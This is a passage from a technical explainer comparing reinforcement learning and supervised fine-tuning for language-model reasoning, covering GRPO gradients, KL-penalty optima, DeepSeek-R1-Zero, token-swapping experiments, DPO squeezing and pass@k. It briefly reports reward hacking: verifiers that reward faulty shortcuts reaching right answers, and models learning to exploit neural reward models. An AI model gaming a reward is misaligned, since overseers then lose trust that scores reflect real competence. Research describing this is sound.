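The assumption seems reasonable for most mathematics problems, but it only covers flawed reasoning on average. In the same example, a particular faulty shortcut that reaches the right answer 60% of the time would have an expected advantage of +0.39. Training would make the shortcut more common, unless the verifier also scored the reasoning, as proof graders do.

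Equal advantages also don't guarantee equal updates per token. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes the GRPO objective with the sum over each answer's tokens divided by the number of tokens in that answer. A token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the downward push it would get in one of 100 tokens. The Dr. GRPO variant removes both this division and the division by σ.

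### Rare correct answers under SFT and RL

The difference between SFT and RL is easiest to see in a policy with only two answers, a correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. A single logit z determines both probabilities through p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p).

Let p be the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and take slopes with respect to the logit of p. SFT on the correct answer maximizes ln p, which has a slope of p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p. The plain policy gradient maximizes p itself, so its slope is p(1 − p). GRPO divides this by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a large group σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's slope is about √(p(1 − p)).

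| Probability of being correct | SFT: 1 − p | Plain policy gradient: p(1 − p) | GRPO, large group: √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |

At p = 0.01, the SFT gradient is 100 times the plain policy gradient and about ten times the GRPO gradient. SFT presents the correct answer at every step, while in RL the model has to generate it first. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls what happens to RL as p approaches zero "gradient starvation", and describes SFT as replacing the probability of encountering a correct answer with 1.

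Small groups make the problem worse. With p = 0.01 and eight samples per group, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick's formula gives an average GRPO slope of 0.026 across all groups, about a quarter of the large-group value. A group would need 69 samples to have an even chance of containing at least one correct answer.

All three methods would reach their maximum at p = 1, but they weight prompts differently. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the function of p that each algorithm maximizes. For the plain policy gradient, it is p itself. For GRPO, it is close to the arcsine of √p, which rises more steeply near 0 and 1, so very hard and very easy problems get more weight. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, problems with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total gradient with GRPO's division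 by σ, and 13.9% without it. These figures are for large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the gap shrank to 17.0% against 14.3%.

The same simulation suggests that the weighting matters for hard problems. Bay and Yearick trained 6,000 one-logit policies for 150 steps, with starting solve rates drawn from Big-Math. GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. But each simulated problem had its own logit, so learning one problem couldn't help or harm another. The simulation doesn't test what happens when problems share parameters, as they do in a language model.

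*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes climbing ln p directly, as SFT does in the two-answer case. The logarithm can be written as a series,

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and ordinary RL climbs only the first term. The later terms contain the probability that two, three or more attempts all fail, which connects the method to pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the resulting gradient is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by 1/p. *ANCORA* (2026) approximates it by dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. One success among eight answers then has eight times the weight it has under REINFORCE.

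This helps only when a group contains at least one success. At p = 0.01 with eight samples, 7.7% of groups do, so the average slope is about 0.077. That is three times GRPO's slope but less than a tenth of SFT's, which is 0.99.

The two-answer policy favors SFT in one respect, because it has only one correct answer. In a real model, SFT raises the probability of the particular string supplied and may lower the probability of the model's own correct wordings, such as "It is 42." in the earlier example. RL can raise the probability of any correct answer that the model samples.

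### Writing SFT as RL, and RL as SFT

SFT can be written exactly as a policy gradient. Let y* be the supplied answer, and give a sampled answer the reward 1 / π(y* | x) if it matches y* word for word and 0 otherwise, treating the reward as a constant when differentiating. The model samples y* with probability π(y* | x), so the expected gradient is

π(y* | x) × (1 / π(y* | x)) × ∇ln π(y* | x) = ∇ln π(y* | x)

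which is the SFT update. The less likely the supplied answer, the larger the implicit reward. "It is 42.", which had a probability of 0.29 in the earlier example, would have a reward of 3.4. The 1,000-token answer with a probability of 1 in 23,000 would have a reward of 23,000.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats this growing reward as a flaw in SFT and proposes DFT, the weighting method described earlier, to cancel the 1 / π. The criticism is partly right, since most of the SFT update comes from tokens that the model finds unlikely. But the huge rewards exist only in the rewritten formula. SFT trains on y* directly, without needing the model to sample it, so it doesn't have the noise that an RL run with such rewards would have.

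The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose N₊ of N sampled answers are correct. Wrong answers have a reward of 0 and drop out of the REINFORCE estimate, which leaves

(N₊ / N) × (average ∇ln π over the correct answers)

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that when correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the policy-gradient step is an SFT step on the model's own correct answers, multiplied by N₊ / N, the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. If two of eight answers are correct, the step is a quarter as large as the SFT step. GRPO also subtracts a baseline, which explicitly pushes the model away from the wrong answers, but the expected direction is the same if the result isn't divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards.

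Rejection sampling is a simpler procedure that uses this equivalence. The developers sample many answers from a fixed model, keep the ones the verifier accepts, and run ordinary SFT on those. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* finds that this approximately performs gradient ascent on ln p, because every prompt with at least one accepted answer can contribute a full training example, however rare accepted answers are. Unlike in RL, the developers don't sample new answers after each update, although they can repeat the whole procedure.

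### The optimum under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) warn in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the reward is the only objective, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct answers tie, so a model that always writes the same correct answer has the same expected reward as one that writes a hundred different correct answers.

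The KL penalty described earlier breaks the tie. With π₀ for the policy at the start of RL, the objective is

J_β = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

with natural logarithms in the KL divergence. The policy that maximises it has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, describe π* as a reward-tilted version of the starting distribution, and their proof takes only a few lines. Taking the logarithm of π* and solving for the reward gives

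r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z

Putting this into J_β makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J_β = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, the policy being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, in which the starting policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence and π* is the posterior.

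With rewards of 0 and 1, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by exp(1/β), each wrong answer's probability stays the same, and then all of them are divided by Z. Let the starting policy have a coverage of 10%, meaning that it gives correct answers a total probability of 0.1. For β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39, and the optimum gives correct answers a probability of

0.1 × 7.39 / (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9) = 0.45

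For β = 0.25, the multiplier is 54.6 and the probability of a correct answer is 0.86. The model still has a 14% chance of answering wrongly even when training succeeds, because raising accuracy further would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward.

The next table splits the 10% between two correct answers, adds a third that the starting policy never writes, and includes two wrong answers.

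| Answer | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Correct, rare | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Correct, never written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, common | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Wrong, less common | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first correct answer is four times as probable as the second in every column, because both have the same reward and so the same multiplier. The reward moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the proportions within either group. The answer that started at zero stays at zero, since no multiplier can change it. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but the optimum can't raise any correct answer's probability by more than a factor of 1/coverage, which is ten here, so a correct answer that starts at one in a trillion can reach at most one in a hundred billion.

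As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting policy conditioned on being correct. Korbak and colleagues give the same distribution for yes-or-no requirements, such as never producing a curse word. They note that one can sample from such a distribution without any training by discarding unacceptable outputs and trying again. With 10% coverage, this takes ten attempts on average. SFT on answers collected this way has its lowest loss at the same distribution, so in the ideal case rejection sampling and RL with a very small penalty lead to the same distribution.

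### How training departs from the optimum

The formula describes where training would end if it could adjust every answer's probability separately and had unlimited time. Tan and Hong also calculate how the probabilities change during an idealised form of training, the natural gradient flow. At time t, the reward in the exponent is multiplied by (1 − exp(−βt)) / β instead of 1/β. With 10% coverage and β = 0.25, a model would be 58% correct if training stopped at t = 4 and 83% correct if it stopped at t = 12, compared with 86% at the optimum.

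The ratio between two correct answers stays fixed along this ideal path, but ordinary gradient steps change it. In a policy with one logit per answer, the policy gradient on the logit of answer y is π(y)(r(y) − J). At the starting probabilities in the table, that is 0.072 for the common correct answer and 0.018 for the rare one. The common answer's logit therefore rises faster, and the ratio between the two grows, even though both answers receive the same reward. Without a penalty to counteract this, training can leave the model producing only a few of the correct answers it could write at the start.

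An actual run also differs from the exact optimum because it can reward only the answers it samples, whereas the optimum raises the probability of every correct answer, including those the model would write once in a million attempts. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes RL as a local procedure because it changes behaviour at the points the current model reaches. But the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on easier problems may make a correct answer to a hard one likely enough to sample, or make it even rarer.

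Developers also change the objective. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves out the KL penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did. GRPO's division by σ changes the reward's scale from prompt to prompt, so a given β restrains the model more on some prompts than on others. Some developers also replace the reference policy during the run. Suppose training reaches the optimum for β = 0.5, where the model is 45% correct, and the developers make this model the new reference. The next optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39 again, and the model ends up 86% correct. Two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same result as one round at β = 0.25, so each replacement weakens the penalty.

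Many recipes use answers from a slightly outdated model, because sampling a large batch and dividing it among several updates is faster. The GRPO objective corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the objective stops rewarding further change once a probability has changed by that much. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stopped, while a token with probability 0.9 could rise to 1.

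### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early test of RL without prior SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped SFT because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

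The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct result and one for using the tags. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference, and for programming problems, the code was run against test cases. The team avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such reward models in large-scale RL.

| Setting | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
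|---|---|
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Answers per question | 16 |
| Training steps | 10,400 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.001 |
| Reference policy replaced | Every 400 steps |
| Maximum answer length | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from about step 8,200 |

Over the full run, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The team sampled them 8,192 at a time and used each set for 16 updates. Because β was very small and the team repeatedly replaced the reference, the penalty did little overall to keep the model near its starting point.

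Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common result among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also became longer throughout training, and both length and accuracy jumped when the team doubled the length limit. The model checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The team supplied no examples of this behaviour during post-training, and the reward didn't depend on it. Answers that contained it presumably reached the correct result more often, so their tokens had positive advantages more often.

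The run is weaker evidence that RL can create reasoning from nothing. If the model had solved every training problem with a probability of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 would have contained at least one correct answer. Real problems vary, and the model would almost never have solved some of them, but it was clearly far from the case where p is near zero and there are almost no correct answers to reward. The report credits the pre-training data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, for the base model's ability to produce plausible solutions that RL could select. Some of the crawled web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't add these deliberately.

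DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the team went back to the base model and used SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then RL with an added reward for keeping to one language. They collected correct answers from the resulting model by rejection sampling and combined them with other material for a second round of SFT. This round used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of RL added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

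| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the first SFT | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 after the first RL | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1 after the second SFT | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1, final | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The first SFT stage alone raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained over 10,400 steps of RL. The complete pipeline finished only 1.9 points above DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME but 36.7 points above it on following instructions, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward did not measure.

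## Which tokens change after training

A model writes an answer through hundreds or thousands of next-token predictions, and training may change nearly all of them or only a few. Researchers can find out by giving the base and trained models the same text and comparing their predictions at every token.

### Comparing two models on the same text

The text is usually an answer that the trained model generated. Both models receive the prompt and the answer up to some position, and each produces a distribution for the next token. The researchers measure how far apart the two distributions are, add the answer's next token to both contexts, and repeat this at the next position. Because both models always receive the same text, a difference at one position doesn't carry over into later measurements.

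Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence as their measure. With m for the average of the distributions p and q,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The JS divergence is the same whichever model comes first. With natural logarithms it never exceeds about 0.69, even if one model gives zero probability to a token that the other uses. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 before training and 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 afterwards, like the three answers in the earlier example. The JS divergence is then 0.12. Meng and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as high.

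When a model generates its own answer, a different token at one position can change the rest. In one experiment, a base model working on a competition problem adds two counts to get 809, and the software then inserts the next word that an RL-trained model prefers, "Wait". At points like this, the base model's first choice is often "So" or a section heading. "Wait" naturally leads to checking whether the two counts overlap, which the answer then does, whereas a heading would probably have led to the final result. The two models might therefore reach different answers because only one wrote "Wait", even if they would choose the same token at every later position when given the same text.

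Rare changes can affect nearly all long answers. If training changed the preferred token at a random 1% of positions, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain ten changed positions on average, and only about one answer in 23,000 would contain none. Meng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each position, so a thousand differences of only 0.01 add up to 10. Researchers have to swap tokens between the models to find out which changes affect accuracy, because counting the changed positions doesn't show this.

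### How many positions change under RL and SFT

Meng and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RL. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The other used SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe based on GRPO. On answers to the AIME 2024 competition problems, the divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

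These percentages depend partly on the sampling settings. Before comparing the distributions, the team kept only the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, as their sampling software did. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the measured divergence is zero, even if training raised that token's probability from 75% to 99%. But the team repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions had barely changed.

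The average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, lower in the middle and slightly higher again near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Numerals and operators mostly stayed the same, while function words and words that connect steps of reasoning changed more often. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most occurrences of "the" had a low divergence, so the word alone doesn't determine whether a position changes. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also changed some where the base model was confident.

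For comparison, the team used SFT to train the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's answers. SFT changed many more positions than RL and raised the divergence throughout the answer. *SRFT* (2025) reports the same contrast in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT changed probabilities across the whole response, whereas RL changed them for a small subset of tokens and left numbers and mathematical statements mostly unchanged.

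The SFT and RL models differed in training data as well as training method. The SFT model learned from another model's text, which had its own vocabulary and style, while the RL models learned from their own answers. SFT on a model's own correct answers is close to RL without a baseline, so it would presumably change far fewer positions than SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A comparison that included SFT on both kinds of text could separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

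Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, kept more of the setup fixed. They trained OLMo-2 with RL and with SFT on the same maths problems, using similar settings, and saved 20 checkpoints to follow how the model changed during training. RL produced small gains in maths and a slight loss on tests of knowledge, while SFT produced larger gains and a larger loss. These results fit the token comparisons, but benchmark scores can't show which positions in an answer account for the difference.

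SFT also changes the parameters more than RL does. Meng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data and number of steps, the relative change in parameters was 2.4 times as large with SFT as with RL in Qwen2.5-32B, and 6.9 times as large in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined how SFT changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions, separately on four tasks, including arithmetic and refusals. The activations kept almost the same direction. The cosine similarity between those before and after training was at least 0.96 (1 means no change). Chopra then ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each one into a few features from a large dictionary. In a late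 layer, the similarity between the features before and after training fell as low as 0.56.

A change that looks small by one measure can therefore look large by another. The drop in similarity may exaggerate the change, because the dictionary came from the model before fine-tuning and may fit the new activations poorly. Chopra didn't test RL, so the experiment can't show whether SFT changes a model's internal features more than RL does.

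### Whether the base model already considered the new tokens

In the models that Meng and colleagues tested, RL mostly favored tokens that the base model already ranked highly. They compared the RL and base models' top tokens at positions where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1. At about 30% of these positions, both models had the same top token, so training had changed the probabilities but not the top choice. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of the positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

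Training rarely made a token the most likely choice if the base model had given it a probability below 0.01. This happened at only about 5% of the high-divergence positions for DAPO, and at almost none for SimpleRL. Less than 17% of all positions were high-divergence under DAPO, so these changes occurred at fewer than 1% of positions overall, or up to about 25 in an answer of 3,000 tokens. Meng and colleagues caution that such rare changes may still matter for reasoning, since the stronger DAPO model made them more often.

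Part of the difference comes from clipping. DAPO sets the upper limit at 1.28 times the old probability instead of 1.2, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the higher limit changed more positions than training it with the lower one, and more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given low probability. The largest changes were bigger with the lower limit.

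When SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers changed the model's top token, the new token was less often among the base model's top three than after RL, and more often had a low probability in the base model. This makes sense, since RL can raise the probability only of tokens that the model samples.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions explain the gain in accuracy. As the base model generated each answer, they replaced its token with one sampled from the RL model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They also did the reverse, generating with the RL model and substituting tokens from the base model. The table gives the results for AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

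| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Share of tokens swapped | Swaps per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to add or remove the whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so no single token was decisive. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. On AIME 2025, taking about 13 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy above 14%, slightly higher than the SimpleRL model's 12.7%.

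The base model generated 92% of the tokens in the DAPO experiment, but that figure overstates its contribution to the result. The RL model processed the entire text at every position, and its predictions determined both where its tokens were used and what they were. Similarly, an expert who changed 8% of the words in a student's proof might supply every important idea in it.

### Explaining one model's gain piece by piece

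In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used similar swaps to test several explanations of the gain from RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, without SFT. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, RL raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. The team had removed AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data.

The RL model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", and its 16 attempts at a problem had 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Its answers were twice as long as the base model's and used "Wait" 5.7 times each, up from 0.3. Any of these differences could have caused the gain in accuracy or just accompanied it.

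Zhang and colleagues' main test runs the base model and the RL model together on the same text as it is generated. If the two models' most likely next tokens differ, the software uses the RL model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the same method recovered all of the gain for this model and 87% to 89% for two others, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B.

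All 1,920 combined answers began with "Alright", so the team tried giving the base model that first word and letting it write the rest on its own. They also used fixed rules to insert other typical words.

| How the answer is written | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
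| Base model, with the RL model's top token wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a rule | 4.48% | below zero |
| RL model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

Surprisingly, a single word can recover a third of the gain. The base model's training data presumably included worked solutions that began this way, so the word makes a similar solution more likely to follow. The exact share is uncertain. When the team forced "Alright, I", which is also how the RL model begins, accuracy reached only 11.61%, which recovers 17% of the gain. Accuracy in separate runs of the unmodified base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so some of the difference between the two openings may be chance.

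The later tokens contributed more. With the same opening, using the RL model's choices for these tokens added 5.2 percentage points. Using the base model's top token at the same positions added only 1.5, so most of the gain came from the RL model's choice of tokens rather than from avoiding a random draw.

These later choices are hard to imitate. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, 9,099 replacements changed the text. About 75% of these were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". Forcing "Wait" at fixed points more than halved the base model's accuracy, and doing so after an "Alright" opening reduced it to 0.26%. In a related test, all 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong. The RL model itself writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, though, so a pause seems to help only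 when there is something to check.

It is easier to predict where the models will differ than what the RL model will write. When one position came from the 10% with the largest KL divergence and another from the rest, the base model was more uncertain at the first about 95% of the time. This fits with RL mostly settling choices that the base model had left open.

### Sharpening the base model's distribution

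If RL only made the base model's likely answers more likely, developers could get the same effect without training. Power sampling tries to do this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 would become about 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06. Software can't list every possible answer, so it repeatedly rewrites parts of one answer and accepts or rejects each rewrite by a rule that favours probable answers.

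On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling with α = 4 raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. Accuracy on the 2022 to 2024 problems was 10.0% with or without it. On the 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely next token gave 13.3% with far less compute.

One reason for the difference is that power sampling favours probable answers, whether or not they are correct. In the earlier KL penalty example, the most common wrong answer had a probability of 0.60 and the two correct answers had 0.08 and 0.02. Raising every answer's probability to the fourth power and renormalising gives the wrong answer 0.94 and the two correct answers less than 0.001 combined. RL with a small KL penalty shifts probability towards the correct answers instead, because it multiplies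 only their probabilities. Power sampling should therefore help most on problems that the base model usually solves, which are common in MATH-500 and rare in AIME.

Technical problems may also have contributed. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that stopped without a final result rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a better sampler or a higher limit might improve the results somewhat.

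### Accuracy and variety over many attempts

RL usually makes answers less varied, which can cancel its advantage when a model has many attempts. Zhang and colleagues measured this with pass@k for up to 256 attempts.

| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the RL model's tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

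The combination kept most of the accuracy of RL and solved more problems in 256 attempts than either model alone. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, since that interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7. Using the RL model for 92% of the attempts and the base model for the rest gave 61.5%, so the result didn't come just from having two models available. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with 72.5% for the combination, 66.8% for the RL model and 68.3% for the base model.

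Each method gets the same number of attempts in this comparison, but the combination uses more computation per attempt because it runs two models at every step and its answers are nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model gained nine points when its attempts doubled from 128 to 256, so with equal computation it might match or beat the combination. The combination is useful for locating the gain but impractical for answering questions, since anyone who has the RL model could run that model alone.

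These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The tests of opening words and fixed rules used only Qwen3-4B, and the results may differ for models that usually open their responses differently. Meng and colleagues also tested larger models and found that swapping tokens had a similar effect. Whether such results mean that RL adds new abilities is a separate dispute, since a combination of the two models is neither the base model nor the RL model.

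### Where probability goes when training pushes an answer down

RL and preference training also lower the probability of bad answers, which makes other outputs more likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied this in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. They found that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can shift probability to the output that was already most likely, and called this the squeezing effect.

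The effect follows from the gradient of the softmax. Pushing down token j with a step of size 1 lowers its logit by 1 − π_j and raises the logit of every other token i by π_i. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the biggest increase. The table shows the results of pushing down the least likely token (D) and, separately, the most likely token (A) from the same starting distribution.

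| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Lowering D's probability frees less than 0.01, but A gains 0.08. The rest comes from B and C, which were not in the training example. If B were the start of a good answer, training against D would have made B less likely. Entropy falls from 1.34 bits to about 1.15. Lowering A's probability has the opposite effect, and the alternatives all gain or stay about the same.

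In DPO, the push on the chosen answer counteracts this loss, but not always enough. The effect explains an earlier observation, described in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, that running DPO for too long on answers from another source makes even the desired answers less likely. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can fall together, and that the model becomes more likely to repeat itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. DPO's steps shrink automatically as the model learns to separate the two answers, but often not enough to prevent the damage.

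Preference training can still help despite squeezing. The Olmo 3 team took its rejected answers from a much smaller model, so some were probably easy negatives, but the training still improved the larger model's AIME 2025 score. Squeezing should be less of a problem in RLVR because the wrong answers come from the current model, which tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability. But a long wrong answer still contains some unlikely tokens, which all receive the same negative advantage. If training lowers the probability of those tokens often enough, squeezing could contribute to the loss of variety that Zhang and colleagues measured, though they didn't test this.

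### The claim that alignment is superficial

The idea that post-training changes very little is older than RLVR. The 2023 paper LIMA, which introduced the set of about 1,000 examples described earlier, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

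*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) made an early token-by-token comparison of base models, such as Llama 2, with their chat versions. The chat model's top token was usually among the base model's top five, and the predictions differed most near the start of the answer. With three fixed examples in their prompts, strong base models also performed better on the paper's tests than versions trained with SFT, or with SFT and RL.

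Later work found more behaviour that depends on shallow changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a lightweight add-on that captures the simplest differences between an aligned model and its base. Attaching it to a model that had lost its safety training restored 88% of that training's effect. Refusals fit the hypothesis particularly well because much of the change is in their first few tokens. But *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than these findings suggest.

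The newer experiments confirm the observation behind the hypothesis but weaken its conclusion. RL on mathematics changes few positions, and the new tokens are mostly ones the base model already ranked highly. But in the swapping experiments, these few tokens raised accuracy from 8% to 44% in one model and nearly doubled it in another. If they affected only style, changing the opening word and adding a few well-placed pauses should have recovered most of the gain.

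A high rank for each token also doesn't show that the base model could easily find the whole sequence. If an answer has 40 positions with three plausible tokens at each, there are 3⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹) combinations. Many of them may lead to the right result, since the base model solves some of these problems, but choosing well at all 40 positions is harder than having the right token in the top three each time.

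The hypothesis fits some kinds of SFT better than others. LIMA's 1,000 examples mostly taught a conversational style. Training on 42,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 changed predictions throughout the answer and more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given low probability. SFT is therefore more superficial when the supplied answers are closer to what the base model would have written.

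## Whether reinforcement adds abilities or selects among existing ones

RL on mathematics mostly favours tokens that the base model already ranked highly, yet favouring a few such tokens per answer can double the model's accuracy. Some researchers describe this as adding abilities, and others as only making the model produce more often what it could already produce. Most of the evidence comes from giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems.

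### Pass@k and why the curves cross

If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, therefore write pass@k, the expected share of N problems solved at least once in k attempts, as

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.05. After training, it solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other half.

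| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each model gets 14 or more attempts per problem. This happens because training has concentrated success on half the problems. If the trained model instead solved every problem with probability 0.45, its pass@1 would be the same and its pass@4 would be 91%.

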